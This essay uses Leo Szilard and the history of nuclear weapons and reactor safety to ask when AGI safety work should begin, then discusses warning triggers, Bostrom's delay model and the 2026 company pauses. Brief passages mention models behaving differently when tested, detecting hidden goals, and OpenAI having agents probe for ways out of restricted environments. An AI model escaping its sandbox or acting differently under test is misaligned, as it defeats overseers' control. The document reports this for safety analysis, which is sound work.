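Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, almost twelve years before the first atomic bomb, and soon realised that it might lead to one. Few people who worry about a future technology have that long to act, so his case is a good test of what early action can achieve.

People had cited Leó Szilárd as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to know whether this was true, so Katja Grace of AI Impacts studied his record in a report for MIRI, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). She concluded that he made several important correct predictions but had much less success in acting on them. MIRI summarised her conclusions in *New report* and described them as not separately vetted.

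### The secret patent

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Grace found it unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military, but concluded that the patent achieved neither. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard wanted attention. Security officials and technical experts would have to examine a secret military patent closely, and Szilard hoped they would then pay for experiments, but they didn't.

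Wellerstein thinks the officials had good reasons. Szilard's patent covered any reaction in which one neutron triggers the release of more than one, but nobody knew of such a reaction. Szilard was imagining something like artificial radioactivity, not the splitting of a nucleus. He planned to bombard one element after another with neutrons, and by Wellerstein's account he wanted to start with iridium, fifteen places before uranium in the periodic table. A British official who funded him in 1934 would have paid for a search based on the wrong mechanism.

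The search might have reached uranium anyway. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard, the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, Szilard was later glad he had not started it in Britain, because the results might have helped Germany build a bomb first. Early research can bring a dangerous technology closer, even if the researcher's motive is safety.

Szilard's five years of thinking about a chain reaction gave him almost no lead in physics, since three others thought of it soon after they learned of fission. But they had not spent years considering what it would mean. The historian Spencer Weart calls Szilard uniquely qualified to face the questions of nuclear energy and secrecy, because he alone had concentrated on them for so long. This preparation is probably the best argument for his early start, which took little more than one man's time.

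### Keeping results out of the journals

In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists in several countries not to publish on chain reactions. In March he and Edward Teller met Enrico Fermi, who wanted to publish but, by Ord's account, agreed to accept the majority's wish. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published two papers. On 29 April, a week after the second, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and the war office started its own project. Grace concluded that the French publication led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes.

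Szilard had no secrecy agreement in place when fission was discovered, and it is hard to see how he could have. He could not have asked physicists in 1936 to keep chain reactions secret without telling them about the idea, and many would have dismissed him as a crank. Someone who foresees a dangerous discovery may have to choose between keeping quiet and seeking agreement on how to handle it.

Szilard had more success in keeping research secret after the French papers. Fermi held back his measurements of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. In May 1940 Louis Turner, an American physicist, agreed to delay a paper on how to make what is now called plutonium. Ord thinks the secrecy about graphite probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged Germany's main source of heavy water, a plant in Norway. But Soviet scientists published accurate graphite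 measurements in 1940, which the Germans apparently never noticed. The Germans also worked out how to make plutonium by July 1940, two months after Turner's letter to Szilard. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference.

Wellerstein considers the campaign for secrecy Szilard's most important contribution, because it led to institutions that lasted. Physicists began by censoring themselves, then journals screened papers, then civilian officials took over, and by 1943 the army ran the system. Its creators expected it to be temporary, but parts of it still exist.

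### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. In the popular account, the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but Grace concluded that the committee does not appear to have caused the programme's later acceleration. Wellerstein suspects that a similar committee would soon have formed anyway, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into fission.

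The committee paid for experiments to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible. By about 1941, the Americans thought a bomb would probably take too much effort to be worth attempting during the war. British scientists then concluded that the United States could build one and sent a report, but the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out what had happened. He won over several influential Americans, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took control from Briggs. The United States began to get serious only in 1941, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *James Hershberg's Interview*. In June 1942 Bush asked for an all-out effort, and President Roosevelt approved his report with the note "VB OK FDR", as Wellerstein's blog Restricted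 Data shows.

Ord gives Szilard more credit. He thinks that Szilard played the largest role in getting the American government involved and that the letter secured some resources for early experiments. In both accounts, two years of official attention produced very little. A funder who has persuaded a government to set up a committee on AGI should not assume that safety work has started.

### A race against a programme that was far behind

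The people who gave the early warning may also have helped to create the danger. Szilard and many of his colleagues wanted an Allied bomb because they feared a German one. But in 1942 Germany gave up on building a bomb in time for the war, and it never got a reactor running. The Americans carried on, destroyed two Japanese cities, and within a few years faced a Soviet Union that had used American research to catch up. Einstein said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing".

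This criticism holds only if the letter mattered. If Wellerstein is right that it did not, Szilard can hardly have started the race by helping to write it. The criticism applies better to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum led to the British programme, which in turn got the American one moving. They argued that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a similar bomb. This was reasonable given what they knew. Ord notes that Germany had more political commitment early on and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

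The Allies' limited effort to check whether Germany was building a bomb is harder to excuse. A War on the Rocks review of a history of American atomic intelligence quotes the judgement that the thought of German superiority drove many American scientists "almost to panic". Yet Ord finds that Britain and the United States did surprisingly little spying on the German programme. One reviewer in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* argues that the Americans could be confident that Germany was not building a bomb only once they had access to German scientists, late in the war. In the meantime, some leading American scientists worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and by mid-1943 they had begun theoretical work on doing the same.

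Better information about a rival's programme could have sped up nuclear work or slowed it, depending on who received it and when. Ord thinks that before 1942 it would probably have sped up the American programme, and that the Germans would very likely have expanded theirs if they had learned in 1942 how much the Americans were doing. But from mid-1942 onwards, accurate reports from Germany might have led some scientists to stop. Anyone who justifies a programme by what a rival is doing therefore needs to keep that information up to date.

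### Losing control of the bomb

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, examines how Szilard, Niels Bohr and other scientists tried and failed to influence nuclear policy. According to Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, it concludes that only the people who make the decisions can reliably influence them, and that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people were not enough.

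In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Churchill refused. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed and was optimistic that Churchill would change his mind. A month later, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the programme secret, continue it after the war and put Bohr under surveillance. This agreement suggests that Roosevelt was mostly being polite to Bohr, although Ord describes Bohr as having convinced him.

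Szilard had a weaker position. In 1940 American military intelligence called him "very pro-German" and advised against employing him on secret work, according to The New York Review of Books. During the Manhattan Project he tried to use his rights to the reactor patents to gain more say over how the project was run. According to Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents*, General Leslie Groves, the project's head, made him choose between giving up those rights and leaving. In May 1945 Szilard failed to persuade Robert Oppenheimer that the bomb should not be used on Japanese cities. On 17 July, the day after the first test, he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it unless Japan had first been told the terms of surrender and given a chance to accept them. The petition went through James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman.

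A commenter on Langosco's review objects that Szilard and Bohr had far more influence than most scientists and failed because the task was very hard. Officials saw them as experts on building the bomb and had no reason to defer to them on using it. Luck mattered too, since Roosevelt died when Szilard had a memorandum ready for him. The commenter also points to experts who did influence policy, such as the biologists who agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in well.

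Oliphant is another counterexample, because he held no office in the American government but helped to change its policy within a few months. However, he was offering officials a weapon they wanted, while Bohr was asking them to share it. Scientists seem to have had influence when their advice suited the people in power. An earlier start might have helped scientists whose advice did not a little, because Bush had told the atomic scientists in 1941 not to discuss policy, and they began to organise seriously only when the bomb was nearly finished.

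### From the Franck Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Plans to control nuclear weapons came at very different times relative to the first test in July 1945:

| Plan | Date | Time from the first test | Earlier preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 5 weeks before | A Chicago report on the future of nuclear science, November 1944 | Officials did not follow it |
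| Acheson–Lilienthal Report | March 1946 | 8 months after | Memoranda by Bohr and by Bush and James Conant in 1944, then Bush's plan of 1945 | Basis of the Baruch Plan |
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | 11 months after | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 years after | An international inspection agency from 1957, a UN resolution in 1961 | Most countries have no nuclear weapons, but the arms race continued |

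In the Franck Report, dated 11 June, James Franck and six colleagues at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They also warned that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union took four. But on 1 June, the committee that advised on the bomb's use had already recommended a surprise attack. Its scientific advisers looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, but reluctantly concluded that there was none. The report might have failed even if it had arrived in May, but the committee would not yet have made up its mind.

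The most detailed plan for international control came from a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer, working for a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants thought inspections alone would fail, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that no country would gain too much if the agreement collapsed. It would supply civilian power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb. Such material is not technically possible, but experts then believed it was.

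Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal, made the plan much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. The Soviet Union would have lost its veto over punishments and had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later. The Soviets replied with a plan under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months and each country would punish its own violators. Zaidi and Dafoe think both governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December 1946 ten members voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The number of American and Soviet nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947, all American, to more than 10,000 by 1959.

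American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Bush and Conant warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the historian Vince Houghton writes that the consensus put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Even so, an earlier start would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", because the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. The earlier drafts did provide a detailed proposal when the recent war and fear of the bomb had made governments willing to consider radical ideas.

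The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of the great powers. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons, although they had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear-armed countries, so they could agree on the treaty even during the Cold War.

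The treaty also took twelve years to put in place. Ireland first raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and the treaty came into force in 1970. Creating the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, had already taken four years, from President Eisenhower's proposal in 1953 to the agency's opening in 1957.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans finds that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 failed, and he blames the way rulers treated their scientists and engineers. The treaty has also not ended the arms race. *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025) reports that the number of nuclear weapons in the world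 is rising for the first time since the Cold War.

### Technical safety had a better record

In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, and the scientists immediately did further calculations. The calculations convinced all of them, including Teller, that such a reaction could not happen. A few people were able to settle the question three years before the first test because it was precise and they knew most of the relevant physics.

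Ord is less sure that they handled the risk well. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had strong reasons to want the answer they got. In a somewhat similar calculation in 1954, American weapons scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion of a hydrogen bomb, and the bomb was three times as powerful as predicted. The 1942 group had three years in which, Ord suggests, it could have asked one team to argue against building the bomb and another to redo the analysis independently.

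Reactor designers also started early. Physicists had known since 1939 that a small share of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds late, so people can control a carefully adjusted reactor by hand. When Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, a physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency control rod. Three others waited above it with a liquid that absorbs neutrons.

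The US Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee in 1947, five years after the first reactor but ten years before the first full-scale American civilian nuclear power station. In 1950 the committee published a rule of thumb for how far members of the public should live from a reactor:

```
distance in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)
```

An early US safety rule barred people from living within one mile of a reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat, or within ten miles of one producing a million. Companies that wanted to build near cities couldn't meet this rule, so designers began to enclose reactors in strong, airtight buildings. When about half of the fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, such a building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building.

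Late safety work could still help. Britain built two reactors at Windscale in a hurry to make plutonium for its bomb. After construction had begun, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on filters for their chimneys, so engineers had to put them at the top. Colleagues called the filters "Cockcroft's Folly". In 1957 one of the reactors caught fire, and the filters trapped much of the radioactive dust.

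The commission did not always follow the American reviewers' advice. In 1956 the committee's successor said there was not enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe, but the commission allowed construction to begin. Congress responded by requiring the reviewers to publish their reports on such applications. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radioactive material.

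Reactor safety was easier to achieve than arms control because owners stood to lose an expensive reactor in an accident, and no rival government had to agree to the precautions. Engineers could also learn from small reactors before they built large ones. AI developers can study smaller models too, but a model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it is being tested. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage because AI, unlike bombs and power stations, is a complex adaptive system.

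### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 often compared AI with nuclear weapons, focusing on the catastrophic harm either technology could do. Ord thinks the atomic bomb is among the most informative cases, but he lists important differences, including that AI is not in itself a weapon and that the world is not on the brink of total war. The differences matter most for how much time people would have to act.

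A stolen bomb design was useless without uranium and factories. By the end of the war, Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, although low-grade ore was too common for this to hold other countries back forever. A trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy and run on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments track these chips much as they track nuclear material. Chip controls could slow the training of new models, but they would do much less to limit the use of a model that had already leaked. Protection against theft therefore has to be ready before a dangerous model exists, whereas building a bomb still took some years after the design was stolen.

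Voluntary restraint is also harder to arrange when there are more developers. The American government ran a single bomb project and could have paused it with one decision. Private companies lead AI development, so a pause would require all the leading ones to agree or a government to compel them. Szilard faced a smaller version of this problem in 1939, when one team's refusal to withhold its results was enough to undo the other teams' silence. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of publishing a dangerous result. The chance that none of them publishes it is 73% with three groups but only 12% with twenty. This is an argument for negotiating voluntary restraint early, while few groups can do the work.

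Nuclear weapons also arrived with unusual suddenness. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics leaves a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, researchers will have more chance to study early versions. But governments might argue for years about whether an AI system had crossed a dangerous threshold, whereas everyone could tell that an atomic bomb had exploded. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate gains little from building more. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so an AI race may have no natural end.

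This history is still only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they recommend studying how people made each decision instead of relying on the outcome. Ord learns somewhat more from it because five countries tried to build a bomb and failed or succeeded at different steps. But Szilard is a biased sample for judging early warnings, since we remember him because the bomb worked. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". To know how often early warnings deserve funding, we would also need to count the people who were as worried as Szilard about inventions that never came.

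### What the nuclear cases imply about the starting date

A nuclear case is evidence about when to start safety research only if an earlier start would have changed the result. Reactor safety meets this condition. If Windscale's designers had planned for filters from the outset, they would not have had to put them at the top of half-built chimneys. The check on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere also meets it, because another team could have reviewed the calculations with little effort in the three years before the Trinity test. In both cases people already knew what kind of accident to prevent.

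Szilard's patent suggests that early safety research should start small. In 1934 a large programme would have studied the wrong reaction, but one person's thinking about the consequences was useful five years later. A funder who does not yet know how AGI will work could reasonably pay for a few people like Szilard and wait before funding a large programme.

The clearest evidence for starting early on treaties is how long they take. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force twelve years after Ireland's proposal. If an agreement on AGI took as long, diplomats would have to begin twelve years before anyone needed it. They might work faster in an emergency, but the Baruch Plan was drafted quickly and failed. Starting earlier would not have made Stalin trust Truman, and an earlier Non-Proliferation Treaty would not necessarily have stopped France and China, which tested bombs in the 1960s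 and did not join until 1992.

The other lessons are mostly about how to act. Szilard needed Joliot-Curie's cooperation, the Manhattan Project's scientists needed better information about Germany, and Bohr needed a president who meant what he said. More time could have helped in each case, but only if the scientists had used it to win over those people or find out what those people were doing.

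## Whether to wait for a warning sign

A funder who isn't sure AGI is near could wait to spend her money until something shows that it is. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who planned this way would wait too long. He expected plenty of signs, but thought people could dispute every one until somebody was running an AGI.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky relied on an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters let what looked like smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

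If students in groups had been as likely to respond as students who were alone, at least one person would have responded in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone responded in only three of the eight groups.

Yudkowsky argues that a group reacts too slowly to an ambiguous threat because nobody wants to look frightened. Each person glances at the others, who are also trying to look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Grace (2021) notes in a reply to him that Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different explanation for the slow reaction, in which people fail to see a danger when those around them are relaxed.

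Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire, because most alarms are false, but people can argue about smoke. He uses "fire alarm" for AGI to mean a signal that would make it just as acceptable to act.

### Why AI progress may not settle the argument

Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky thinks such a forecast often means only that the forecaster doesn't yet see how to build the technology, which feels much the same two years before it arrives as it does fifty years before. People outside the leading project know even less, because the arrival date depends on the best knowledge anyone has, and most researchers don't have that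 knowledge.

Researchers also cannot judge how far away a technology is by how hard their work feels. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies pay their best researchers to attempt what is still difficult, so those researchers will find their jobs hard until the technology arrives.

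Impressive results are also easy to explain away, because the first ones tend to be feats whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

At a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, scores on these questions rose sharply, though not to 80%. The exchange suggests that researchers who were confident AGI was far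 off had thought little about what AI could do in the next two years, but it was only one panel, and neither forecast had failed when Yudkowsky wrote.

Nine years later, experts still disagree about the date as much as Yudkowsky predicted. But the forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys came nineteen years closer between 2016 and 2024. Unless the end is very near, this shift fits poorly with his further prediction that people would stay in roughly the same state of mind until very near the end.

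He also suggests that people examine their own hesitation by imagining that everyone agreed AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what was stopping them.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace doesn't predict a fire alarm for AGI either, but she doubts that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when somebody in a vest told them to. A few films are weak evidence about human behaviour in general, but they cast doubt on the idea that an alarm reliably ends people's hesitation.

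Grace also lists dangers that people acted on without a single decisive event. Concern about the ozone layer started with a few researchers and grew until the US National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976. Several bans on the responsible chemicals seem to have followed. The safety rules for genetic engineering came out of a similar growth in concern, which some scientists opposed until the end. She expects concern about AI to rise in the same uneven way, and more slowly than it should because people are embarrassed to look afraid.

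If she is right, a funder can choose to act at some point as the evidence gradually accumulates, rather than only now or never. To correct for the embarrassment, the funder can act somewhat earlier than feels natural.

The most practical point in Grace's reply is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke will set one off, and an authority requires everyone to leave when it rings. Someone who writes such a rule years before any fire doesn't look frightened. People can also commit themselves by saying that they aren't worried yet but will leave if the alarm goes off. A foundation's board could do this by voting now to release a stated sum if a named event occurs. Grace points out that the quality of such an alarm depends on the judgment of the people who set it.

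### Naming the signs in advance

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed several warning signs in a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, calling them canaries after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. They included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He thought people would have plenty of time after such a sign to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do.

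Fully self-driving cars, one of these signs, already show how hard it is to agree that a sign has appeared. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities but don't drive everywhere, so people can still argue about whether cars are "fully" self-driving. A usable trigger would have to specify the places, conditions and accident rate, and name somebody to judge whether it has been met.

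Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), in which experts draw a diagram of the abilities AI still lacks, with arrows from each ability to the ones it makes possible. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, or warning sign, because progress on it could soon lead to progress elsewhere. The diagram could still leave out the route researchers eventually take, just as a diagram of the atomic bomb drawn in early 1939 would have left out plutonium. It also doesn't show how many years lie between the canary and AGI, which is what a funder most needs to know.

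### How much warning a trigger has to give

Let W be the number of years from the trigger to AGI, and R the lead time still left when the trigger fires. The trigger is early enough only if

W ≥ R

With no preparation, R is the whole lead time D. Preparation makes it smaller. The invented programme for detecting hidden goals in AI systems, which needed eleven years with its original team, shows how much:

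| Finished before the trigger | Years left when it fires |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 |
| Recruitment and training | 10 |
| Also a method that works on small models | 7 |
| Also tests on many models and tasks | 5 |
| Also a law that makes companies use the method once the trigger fires | 3 |

A trigger that comes four years before AGI is too late for a director who has done nothing, but gives one who has finished everything in the table a year to spare. If W is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years, the unprepared director has no chance of being ready, and the prepared one has a 70% chance. Any time people spend arguing about whether the trigger has fired also uses up part of W.

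Triggers can also fail by firing when AGI isn't coming. Suppose (all figures are invented) that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in the years for which an early start matters. A false alarm wastes $500 million on research that won't fit the systems eventually built, and a missed warning loses benefits worth $10 billion. If AGI is coming in those years, a sensitive trigger fires early enough 90% of the time and a strict one 50% of the time. If it isn't, the sensitive trigger still fires 40% of the time and the strict one 5%.

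| Plan | Chance of a missed warning | Chance of a false alarm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0% | 70% | $350 million |
| Wait for the sensitive trigger | 3% | 28% | $440 million |
| Wait for the strict trigger | 15% | 3.5% | $1.52 billion |
| Never start | 30% | 0% | $3 billion |

Starting now is best if a missed warning costs more than 14 times as much as a false alarm. The sensitive trigger is best if the ratio is between about 2 and 14, and the strict trigger is best only if the ratio is below about 2. The ratio for the $1 billion programme described earlier was about 500, so on those figures its funder shouldn't wait for either trigger.

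False alarms also make people less responsive. Grace recalls having to leave an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was fairly unconcerned about fire. Yet buildings keep sensitive alarms because walking outside takes very little effort. A funder can similarly respond to a sign that may well be false with cheap measures, such as commissioning a plan or reserving computing power, and keep the expensive ones for stronger evidence.

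### Developers' danger thresholds

AI companies already use a kind of trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" in cyber capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

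OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High, according to its system card. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), about seven months after the first High model.

Suppose somebody had taken the High rating as the signal to prepare for a Critical model. In seven months, existing staff could test new models, tighten access to them and warn the operators of important computer systems. A short fellowship could move some experienced engineers into safety work. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

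Seven months is far too short for most safety research. The EU's AI Act and training from human feedback each took more than three years. Anyone who needed a new law or a new technique by September 2026 had to begin years before the High rating. The next interval could be longer or shorter, and crossing a cyber threshold is weak evidence of how near AGI is.

A threshold also depends on the company's willingness to act when a model crosses it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reason for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies are most tempted to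 skip precautions in a close race, so the old pledge would have mattered most in the cases that the new policy exempts. A funder who was relying on a company to stop at a threshold needs to check that it still intends to.

### Whether delay can make up for a late start

Safety researchers who start too late could still finish in time if developers postponed AGI. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long such a postponement should last. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He argues that for them, launching superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

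His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%.

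Waiting can be better still, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. But people go on dying while they wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and p₀ the risk of catastrophe today. If safety work reduces that risk by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), and the best delay in years is

```
t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]
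```

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

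The case for launching at a 19% risk of killing everyone depends heavily on the person-affecting premise. Suppose instead that the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year before the launch and none afterwards. With the same starting risk and a 10% yearly reduction, the best delay rises from 9 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls to about 1%. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations.

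He then considers a more realistic case in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers could study the system itself and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. The best plan in this model is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

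This version of the model doesn't support starting safety research late. The rapid progress that Bostrom expects in the first weeks of a pause requires people who already know what to test, and a funder can't train them in that time. The pause may also be short, because a company that pauses alone can't safely wait longer than its lead lasts, and Bostrom notes that any lead a developer has is a matter of months.

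He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or to the military. Better chips and algorithms may accumulate during the pause and cause a dangerous leap when it ends.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026, mostly after security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

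| Company | Period | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Summer | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
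| Anthropic | November to January | The first stage of training its next model | At least 6 weeks |

In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to be "sort of paused" without a formal agreement requiring it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for "an extra year or two" so that safety work could keep up. The US government refused to slow development. President Trump said that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

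The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, the company set AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. This is useful evidence of what a prepared team can do in less than two weeks, but weaker evidence that the systems are now secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and another model, Sol, by late November.

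On 30 November Amodei announced the longest of these delays. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would not begin training its next model before January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

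ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also reported that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled. Six weeks is short at that pace, since a company that stopped completely for that long would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

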